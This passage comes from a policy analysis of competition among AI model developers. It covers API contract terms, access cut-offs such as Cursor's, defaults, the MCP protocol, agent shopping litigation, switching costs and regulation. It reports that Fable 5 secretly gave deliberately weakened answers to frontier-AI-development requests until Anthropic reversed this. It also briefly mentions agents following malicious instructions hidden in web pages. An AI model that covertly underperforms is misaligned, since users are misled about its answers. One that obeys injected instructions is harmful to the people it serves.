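Suspension can hurt a builder more than termination because it can take effect immediately. Anthropic promises only to make reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. Both companies' contracts generally exclude claims for lost profits and limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

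A builder may also lose the service before it can get a ruling. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for informal talks before either side can start arbitration, but the service can end after 30 days. A builder could still ask a court for an urgent order. OpenAI's informal period is 60 days. Its agreement lets either side go straight to court to stop abuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property, an exception OpenAI is more likely to need than a builder is.

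Developers can give much longer notice when they retire a model for everyone. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the shutdown six months ahead, its usual notice for generally available models. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same day. Even with long notice, a builder may face a higher bill, because OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token.

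Neither contract gives the customer a right to future models. A builder that loses access only to new models can keep working, but model developers typically stay at the frontier for only a few months, so a coding tool without new models would soon be worse than its rivals.

The three companies' rules on data are similar for paying customers. Anthropic may not train models on API customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI may do so only if the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas notes that Google may use content from unpaid use of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not content from paid use. Even with these limits, a model developer can see from its own sales which builders are growing fast, and therefore which markets are worth entering. All three companies may also use customers' suggestions freely, so a builder that requests a feature may be helping to design a competing product.

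A developer that promises not to train on data may still store it. Anthropic required prompts and answers from its Fable 5 model to be stored for up to 30 days for its safety filters, and for up to two years if they were flagged as violations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason.

### Who lost access, and why

According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up, which made a coding tool. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. Brookings notes that Anthropic may have had a commercial motive, because it was building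 up its own coding tool, Claude Code, for the same customers. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI staff had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with their own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, so the dispute was partly about how to distinguish testing from development. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model.

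Seven months later, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, began a dispute over Cursor. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November, 76 days later, and ruled out providing future models. OpenAI said this was the longest notice its contract allowed. Unlike the standard agreement, its custom contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a takeover.

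OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to AI Central, Musk's admission was about using OpenAI's models to generate training data, a practice he called an industry standard.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, quoted by tbreak, said the company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor's customers could have kept using those models through their own OpenAI accounts, at standard API prices. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) thought the decision would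 strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models.

The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had specifically planned to withhold.

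OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement has stronger protections for OpenAI's models and outputs, but that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The protections are not public either, so outsiders can't judge whether they resolve OpenAI's original concern. Clubic relays guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity. The agreement is consistent with OpenAI's stated concern about misuse, but also with hard bargaining, in which a threat to end supply helped OpenAI win better terms.

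### Five per cent or 80 per cent

Cursor relied little on OpenAI, which limited what it could lose. Suppose two companies each have 100 features, and each feature runs on one supplier's model. A supplier that serves 5 features at the first company and 80 at the second cuts both off. If each company can move one feature a day to another supplier, the first needs 5 days to restore its features and the second needs 80.

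| Notice | First company's features still to move | Second company's features still to move |
|---|---|---|
| 76 days | 0 | 4 |
| 30 days | 0 | 50 |
| 5 days | 0 | 75 |

With 30 days' notice, the second company has 50 features out of service when the supply ends. It restores one a day, so it loses 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 feature-days of service. If each feature earns $400 a day, the company loses $510,000 in revenue, even if every customer returns. It probably couldn't recover any lost profit under the standard contracts.

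The second company must also find far more capacity. If every feature handles the same traffic, its other suppliers must carry five times as much as before, while the first company's other suppliers must carry only about 5 per cent more.

A supplier's low share of traffic can understate how much a company depends on it. If the customers who pay most insist on that supplier's model, losing it may cost the company much more than 5 per cent of revenue. Replacing a minor supplier can also increase dependence on a major one. Brookings says Cursor was built largely on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could have gained influence over Cursor if OpenAI had stopped supplying it and users had switched to Claude.

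### Enforcing the terms inside the model

Contract clauses deter only customers who fear that the developer will discover a breach. The developer of a hosted model can also limit the model's help when a request arrives. Anthropic did this when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that screened for requests about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models.

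Fable gave deliberately less useful answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling users, whereas its filters for cybersecurity and biology worked openly. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests and restrictions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

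That is 3,000 requests in every 10 million. Most customers would never trigger the limit, but a researcher who worked on training methods might trigger it every day. If the model refused openly, she could try another one, but a weakened answer could lead her to search for a mistake in her own code or publish a comparison that underrated Fable.

Anthropic argued that limits inside the model would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding these limits. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

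This argument is reasonable for people trying to evade the limits, but secrecy also made it hard for honest users to notice and report false alarms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

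Anthropic apologised and reversed the secrecy policy within about a day. Under the revised rule, flagged requests go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. It kept the limit on frontier AI development, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

The change helps builders because their software can detect a refusal and send the request to another supplier. It doesn't settle how broadly Anthropic may define frontier AI development. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports developers' fears that such limits could spread to basic features of AI-powered apps. If that happens, visible refusals at least let builders document it.

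### When the developer sells a rival product

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, although Cursor was already one of its best customers. Brookings cites estimates that by March 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70 per cent of it. Claude Code later overtook both rivals in revenue. Cursor responded partly by offering its own model, which The Decoder describes as an adapted version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

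Developers have a strong financial reason to enter their customers' markets. As models become more alike and their prices fall, developers need the higher profits from finished products to pay for data centres. The Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, whose analysis Brookings draws on, warns that this puts developers in competition with the companies that buy their models.

Weeks before launching Claude Design, Anthropic asked design companies including Figma and Canva to take part as partners. The Information reported, according to The Decoder, that Anthropic then expanded the product shortly before release, so that it competed directly with its partners' products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid in their communications".

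A model developer can compete fairly with its customers. Many programmers preferred Claude Code, and they would have been worse off if Anthropic had been forbidden to make it. A developer is self-preferencing when it uses its control of the model to give its own app an advantage that rivals cannot get. The price gap between subscriptions and API use can create such an advantage. Besides price, a customer or regulator should check when each app gets a new model, how fast the model responds, what usage limits apply and which features the API omits.

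A developer should explain any difference in treatment, and it may have a good reason. For example, it may test a feature in its own app first because its engineers can quickly fix problems there. Comparing a builder that competes with the developer to a similar one that doesn't can help test the explanation. If both wait three weeks for a new model, a chip shortage may be the cause. If only the competitor waits, a shortage doesn't explain why the developer made that builder wait and not the other, and the developer should have to give another reason.

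On this test, Claude Code's launch was ordinary competition. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf was more suspect because it singled out one customer because of that customer's expected owner, although many companies would refuse to supply a direct rival. The dispute with Figma was mainly about candour and information. It would be self-preferencing if Anthropic had used its control of the models to disadvantage Figma's product, but the published account doesn't establish that. Fable 5's limits treated outsiders worse than Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic later imposed a 14-day wait on its own research, but this narrows the difference only briefly.

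A refusal to supply a model does most damage when builders have no alternative supplier. Brookings considers exclusion hard to sustain while several companies offer similarly capable models and Chinese developers offer cheap open ones. But it also cites Menlo Ventures figures that gave Anthropic 40 per cent of the $37 billion enterprise market in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, of 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. A builder refused by all three would have to rely on suppliers with the remaining 12 per cent of the market. Brookings favours legal duties of non-discrimination, but a developer can also reduce the risk by changing its own contracts.

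### Terms that would leave builders safer

Longer notice would help dependent builders most directly. If developers gave 180 days' notice before ending supply, roughly what OpenAI gives before retiring a model, the company with 80 features to move would finish with 100 days to spare. But the developer would have to reserve computing capacity for a departing customer and keep supplying that customer even if it distrusted them. If OpenAI's suspicions about SpaceX had been correct, 180 days' notice instead of 76 would have given SpaceX another 104 days to collect outputs. A fair clause would therefore let the developer act faster on evidence of serious abuse, but it should define what evidence is enough.

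Builders could assess the risk more easily if a developer published its grounds for refusing access. The developer could list the products it considers competitors and exempt those that were on sale before its own. The solicitors' tool would then be protected when the developer entered the legal market. But the developer would have to keep supplying established rivals, and a public list might reveal its plans or help customers evade the rules on technicalities. It could limit these drawbacks by protecting existing products but not every new product from the same builder.

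An appeal is useful only if the builder can stay in business until the decision. An independent arbitrator could hear urgent cases within the notice period, while the developer continued to provide existing models at the usual volume. The developer would have to pay legal fees and accept delays. It might also have to reveal how it detects distillation, though it could show that evidence to the arbitrator in confidence. For suspected cyberattacks or other immediate dangers, the developer should be able to suspend access first and defend the decision afterwards.

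Equal access to new models can be the most expensive promise, because developers often lack the chips to serve everyone at launch. Suppose a developer can supply 100 units of computing, while its own app needs 80 and builders need 120. It earns $2 per unit from the app and $1 from builders. If it serves its app first, it earns:

80 × $2 + 20 × $1 = $180

If it divides capacity in proportion to demand, the app gets 40 units and builders get 60:

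40 × $2 + 60 × $1 = $140

Equal access costs the developer $40, or 22 per cent of its launch revenue, until it has more chips. It could reduce this cost by giving its own app a short head start, such as two weeks, and publishing the limit in advance. Builders would still start later than the developer's app, but they could plan for the delay and would be able to see if the developer exceeded the limit.

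Large customers can already negotiate some of these protections. Under the May 2025 agreement, for example, changes to OpenAI's terms generally don't affect order forms that both sides have signed. Small builders that buy through an automated page don't get this protection, and few could persuade a developer to write them a special contract, so they depend on the developer's standard terms.

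## Setting defaults, connections and the cost of leaving

A builder with secure contract terms still has to reach people, and many people use whichever assistant their phone or office program opens first. The company that makes the phone or program chooses that default. Assistant makers decide which outside tools an assistant may use and what customers can take with them when they leave. Economists have measured the effect of defaults most carefully in web search, where Google has about 90 per cent of the world market.

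### Paying people to try Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. At the start, 96 per cent of them used Google for most searches. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

In the first treatment, people had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. In the second, most people were offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, after which they chose freely. Of all the Google users offered the money, 58 per cent accepted, and a third of those who accepted kept Bing, or about 19 per cent of everyone offered it. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

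In the third treatment, the researchers offered participants $10 to change their default for two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. Of the Google users in this group, 81 per cent accepted, and 46 per cent of those were still using Bing two months later. When asked why, 38 per cent of the remaining Bing users said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Users can therefore stay with a default because they come to like the product or because they neglect to change it.

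Allcott and colleagues used these results to model the US desktop market and simulate possible remedies. In the model, the effort of changing a setting hardly mattered, but 34 per cent of users were persistently inattentive to their default.

| Simulated change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on consumers, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No switching costs, inattention or wrong beliefs about quality | From 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 |
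| Choice screen when Chrome is first installed | Up 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default at first, then a choice screen | Up 15 points | Almost none |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | Almost none | Almost none |

A choice screen at installation changes little because people choose the product they already know. Making Bing everyone's default changes a lot, but it harms the many people who strongly prefer Google and never switch back. A delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because users try Bing before they decide.

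Other studies of choice screens broadly agree. Allcott and colleagues cite an analysis by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found the European Union's choice screen for search engines had small effects. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that the order and presentation of a browser choice screen affected what people picked, but its participants used a simulation. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that will extend this work to iPhones. Its 15 conditions include lists that put Google last or leave it out, and a second phase will check whether changes persist.

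### How far this applies to assistants

Experience probably matters more for assistants than for search engines. Models improve every few months, so someone who tried Gemini or Claude a year ago may have an outdated opinion of it. But the finding that switching costs are negligible may not apply to assistants, because an assistant that has learned about its user is harder to replace than a search engine. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and its participants were richer and better educated than the average American.

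ChatGPT became the most popular assistant even though OpenAI had no phone operating system, search engine or office suite in which to make it the default. This is evidence that defaults are not decisive, but Gemini's growth through Google's products is evidence that they still help.

Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones in 2025, though Android users can choose a different assistant in their settings. On an iPhone, the side button normally opens Apple's Siri, which has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since late 2024. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Gemini models. The deal gave Google a place on both main phone systems, although Apple controls what iPhone users see and could later change its supplier. Regulators should therefore ask which model an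 assistant runs on as well as which assistant is preset.

Since 2024, Google has shown AI-written answers above many of its search results, so people can use its AI without choosing an assistant. Google was paying about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. In 2025, a US court limited such contracts to one year but did not ban the payments.

Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions in January 2025 and raised the US price by $3 a month. Existing subscribers could move to a cheaper plan without it. At work, employers usually buy the software and approve the tools, so employees may not be able to change the default.

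Investors appear to value this kind of distribution. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) examines share prices after the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35.1 per cent and MiniMax fell 17.1 per cent, while Alibaba, which also has cloud and shopping businesses, fell only 0.7 per cent. Other news also moved markets in those days, so Taboga treats the pattern as descriptive, not causal.

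A platform owner can make its own assistant the default, and it can also shut competitors out, as Meta did with rival chatbots on WhatsApp before competition authorities intervened.

### How one protocol connects any model to any tool

A model can tell a user how to book a meeting room, but it can't book one without a connection to the booking system. Before there was a common standard for these connections, developers had to build a separate one for each combination of assistant and tool.

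Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to solve this problem. Suppose a company wants assistants to use its room-booking system. It writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the system's functions. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the inputs the function needs, such as a date and a number of people. A user connects this server to her assistant and logs in to her booking account.

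When she asks for a room on Tuesday, the assistant's app sends the model her request and the list. The model replies with a structured message that names the booking function and fills in its inputs. The app checks that she has allowed this action and forwards the message to the server, which books the room and returns a confirmation. The app then gives the confirmation to the model, which can answer her or use another tool.

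This exchange works the same way whichever company trained the model. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade article, explains how a shared protocol reduces the amount of software needed. Connecting n models to m tools separately requires up to n × m pieces of software, while a shared protocol requires about n + m. For 5 models and 200 tools, that is about 205 instead of up to 1,000.

A revision in July 2026 made servers cheaper to run on a large scale. Previously, a server often had to store information about each session, so a user's requests had to keep reaching the same machine. Now every request carries the information needed to process it, so any machine can answer. According to @IT, an application that still needs to keep track of unfinished work must now do so itself.

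MCP has spread far beyond Anthropic's products. A Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it, and put monthly downloads of MCP's software kits at 97 million. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to 500 million. Automated downloads can inflate these counts, but actual use is also high. According to @IT's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, Claude alone made more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through compatible connections in early 2026.

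### What Anthropic gave away

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

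Anthropic's employees still have the most influence over those decisions. The Model Context Protocol's governance rules let Lead Maintainers veto any decision and appoint or remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. The two Lead Maintainers who signed *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) in August both work for Anthropic. The donation made the protocol's ownership and funding more neutral than its technical leadership.

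Even so, Anthropic can no longer close the protocol to a competitor, sell it or use an exclusive set of connections to attract customers to Claude. If the maintainers began to favour Claude, other companies could copy the openly licensed specification and develop their own version. This check is useful but weak, because those companies would then have to persuade the owners of thousands of servers to support the new version.

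In return, Anthropic's customers got many more tools than the company could have connected by itself. This exchange suited a developer with a small share of the consumer market. Economists have long observed that a dominant company has more to lose from compatibility, because it gives smaller rivals' customers the same connections.

A company that uses a common protocol can also still decide who may connect and on what terms. *Agents At The Door* describes how Google opened its smart-home system to Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants through MCP in September 2026. Google limited early access to American subscribers on a $20 monthly plan and barred assistants from unlocking doors. The ban has an obvious safety reason, but Google alone sets all these conditions.

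### Directories inside assistants

The company that owns an assistant can control connections by choosing which tools its users see. OpenAI introduced apps built on MCP inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and opened a directory of them that December. Companies submit apps to OpenAI for review, and OpenAI said it might feature better-designed ones more prominently in the directory and in conversations. A hotel company can therefore write one server that would work with every major assistant, but still need approval from each assistant's owner for users to find it easily.

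*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that MCP lowers switching costs, but that the apps using it still control the choice of model, the log-in and the way tools appear to users. An open standard can even strengthen a popular assistant, because every new tool makes it more useful too.

Platform owners have good reason to review apps for security. *Agents At The Door* reports that a package connecting agents to an email service gained hidden code that passed on the emails it handled. Few users could have spotted this, and an agent often has access to several accounts at once. Security reviews can prevent such thefts, but they also allow an owner to delay an app that competes with its own.

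Ranking may matter more in an assistant than in an ordinary app store, because a store shows many results, whereas an assistant may pick one app and use it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can greatly change sellers' market shares. Suppose two hotel apps each receive half of 100,000 monthly requests. If an update changes the split to 80 and 20 per cent, the second app loses 30,000 requests a month, even though neither app changed and nobody intended the result.

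An assistant's owner could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria for approving and ranking apps, labelling paid placements and letting users choose a preferred app for each task. Outside researchers could then send the same requests before and after an update and compare which apps the assistant chooses.

### May an agent shop on Amazon?

Some agents can operate a website through a browser much as a person does, so they don't need the tool's owner to provide a connection. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of entering customer accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also alleged that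 Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising revenue, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Both arguments have some force. A shop has good reasons for wanting to know whether a person or a program is using an account, and Amazon does earn money from steering its customers' attention.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal computer-hacking law. The appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the agent as their tool, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid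 To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. This goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary order and found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws it had relied on. The lawsuit continues in the lower court. The ruling depends on the user directing the agent, so it may not protect an agent that visits sites on its own initiative. It also does not require Amazon to make its site work well for agents.

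### Whose agent is it?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) hope that agents will open up closed platforms in general. Companies often keep their services incompatible because connections are expensive to build and incompatibility keeps customers from leaving. An agent can cheaply translate one service's data into another's format. If a service offers no suitable interface for software, the agent can click through its web pages. People could then use two competing services together or switch between them without either company's help.

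Agents are becoming good enough for this. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best result rose from 8.87 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 per cent for people. But operators of real websites may try to keep agents out, which the test doesn't include. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, has a system that sends suspected AI crawlers through pages of meaningless text. Agents can also misread a field and corrupt data without anyone noticing, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

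Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry more about who controls the agent. Their paper, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguishes platform agents, which serve the company that provides them, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. If someone asks a platform agent to buy a washing machine, it might recommend a model whose maker pays commission, and the buyer would probably not see the alternatives. An advocate would have no obligations to sellers, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

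Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default because large platforms already have the users, data and money, and need a return on their AI investment. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and news would know far more about them than any one website does. Its provider could use this knowledge to influence what they buy or believe.

Marro and Torr accept part of this argument, agreeing that agents may simply move lock-in from websites to the agents themselves, since a popular agent could demand concessions from shops and favour its partners. The two papers differ mainly in that Marro and Torr think cheap connections make competition much easier, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also want public access to computing power, independent models, open standards and regulation.

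The appeals ruling in the Amazon dispute makes it easier for users to bring an agent of their choice, but it does not guarantee that Perplexity's agent will put their interests first. Marro and Torr suggest that agents record which services they considered and why they chose one. Such a log would help a buyer only if it were complete, so an outside auditor would have to check it. Someone also has to pay for agents that act in users' interests. A user who runs an open model on a laptop avoids dependence on a platform, but gets a weaker agent than the strongest hosted ones.

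### Moving house between assistants

Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years and wants to move to Claude can request an export in ChatGPT's settings and download an archive of her chats. She can give selected chats to Claude as files, but a long archive may exceed what Claude can read at once.

An assistant's memory is the set of facts and preferences it keeps between chats. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to import this memory into Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into her old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her, and she pastes the answer into Claude. This takes minutes, but it transfers only what the old assistant lists. Checking the text before importing it lets her correct any mistakes and remove any private details she doesn't want to give to another company.

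A custom agent takes more work to move. It usually consists of written instructions, reference files and connected tools. Its creator can copy the instructions, upload the original files again and reconnect the tools, but then has to test the agent, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. A user who didn't create the agent may not be able to see its instructions.

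| | What she can take | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | An archive of the text | The ability to continue old chats where they stopped |
| Memory | A written summary | Details the old assistant used but didn't list |
| Custom agent | Instructions and original files | Adjustments to the old model, shared links and existing users |
| Connected tools | Tools that support MCP | Log-ins, permissions and tools that only the old assistant offers |

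People who switch agents may not notice their biggest loss, which is the tacit knowledge that an agent gains over years of use. Kapoor and colleagues describe this knowledge, which includes how much detail a person wants and which requests she usually changes. No standard format captures it. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, leaving could therefore become harder even as the price of using a model falls.

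Developers have some reason to be careful with exports, since a thief who takes over an account could download years of private conversations in one file. Identity checks and a short delay would reduce that danger without preventing honest customers from leaving. A user can make leaving easier by keeping her instructions and important files outside the assistant, and by trying a second assistant before she needs it.

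### Do business customers switch?

Builders who buy models through an API have less personal history to move when they switch. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily use on the aggregator OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and found that customers adopted better models within weeks, though not necessarily from a different developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, with no obvious effect on competing models. Users of the same coding app chose several models, but the data can't show whether each person used several or different people preferred different ones.

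A larger study by Demirer and colleagues, which replaced Fradkin's, found even faster turnover. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none had existed in February. The study's evidence on firms comes from Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones at the time. That evidence is therefore good support for the claim that firms try new models, but weak support for the claim that they leave a developer.

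*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports a survey in which 11 per cent of enterprise teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose from 12 to 40 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent. Spending shares can shift even when few teams switch if firms mostly add providers. A firm that spends $1 million with one provider and then adds $2 million with another has cut the first one's share from 100 to 33 per cent without moving any work.

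Customers respond much more to price when the products are identical. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host of an open model cuts its price by 10 per cent, its usage rises by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026) found that, across different models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This second estimate probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more. Still, the gap suggests that being able to buy the same model elsewhere gives customers more bargaining power than having many different models to choose from.

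The technical cost of moving long conversations to a new provider is fairly small. With prompt caching, the old provider can reread a conversation cheaply, but a new provider must process it all from the start. Suppose a builder has 10,000 open customer conversations of 100,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, the old provider charges $200 to reread them once ($0.20 per million tokens), while a new provider with the same prices charges $5,000 to process and store them ($5 per million).

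The builder pays that cost only once, and the old provider also charges to process the text again after its stored copy expires. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested such a move by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. When neither provider had the text stored, sending 100,000 tokens cost 44.3 per cent less with the new provider than with the old one. A builder can therefore start by moving customers whose stored conversations have expired, and leave those with active conversations on the old provider until the conversations end.

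## What regulation has corrected after release

Governments can still act on a product already on the market when customers can't easily leave and the company won't change its design. They have done so against Google, Meta and Anthropic in cases involving AI. The fastest correction took a few hours and the slowest took more than five years.

### The tools

A competition case tests whether a company has broken a general law, such as the US ban on monopolising a market. A court can order a remedy only after the authority has defined the market, proved that the company has power in it and shown that its conduct harmed competition.

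The European Commission can impose an interim order before its final decision if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition. The drawback is that the company may later turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Conduct rules apply without anyone proving harm first. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as a search engine or a messaging app. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Under the British regime, in force since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gives a company "strategic market status" and then writes rules specific to it. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. The designation covered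 the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers move their data and applications elsewhere. Providers can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. Switching charges end in January 2027.

Export controls let a government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country. They are meant to protect national security rather than competition, but they can take a product off the market faster than any of the other tools.

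### Google's search contracts

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google was a monopolist, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). He issued his opinion on remedies in September 2025, followed on 5 December by a final judgment that sets up a six-year regime.

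The conduct began long before the lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites the court's finding that the contracts had protected Google from genuine competition for more than ten years. They denied rivals the user queries that a search engine needs to improve. They also gave Apple, which received $20 billion from Google in 2022, a reason not to launch its own search engine.

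Generative AI hardly existed as a business when the case began, but the judgment covers it. Google may not use exclusive contracts to distribute its AI products, a restriction Google itself proposed. AI companies can also receive the help the court ordered for rival search engines if they plan to compete in or with the search market and meet privacy and security standards.

Google must give rivals a one-time snapshot of data from its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. For five years it must also supply them with its search results and text adverts, so that they can offer a decent service while they build their own. In the first year a rival, such as an AI assistant, may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries and must find another source for the rest. The limit then falls.

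Mehta refused two stronger remedies. He found the causal link between the contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify forcing Google to sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying to be the default, as long as the companies it pays can change the default every year. He accepted that these payments might weaken the other remedies, but feared that a ban would hurt the phone and browser makers that rely on them for part of their income. The rise of AI made him more comfortable with this choice, because AI companies have more money to bid for defaults than Google's older rivals had. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

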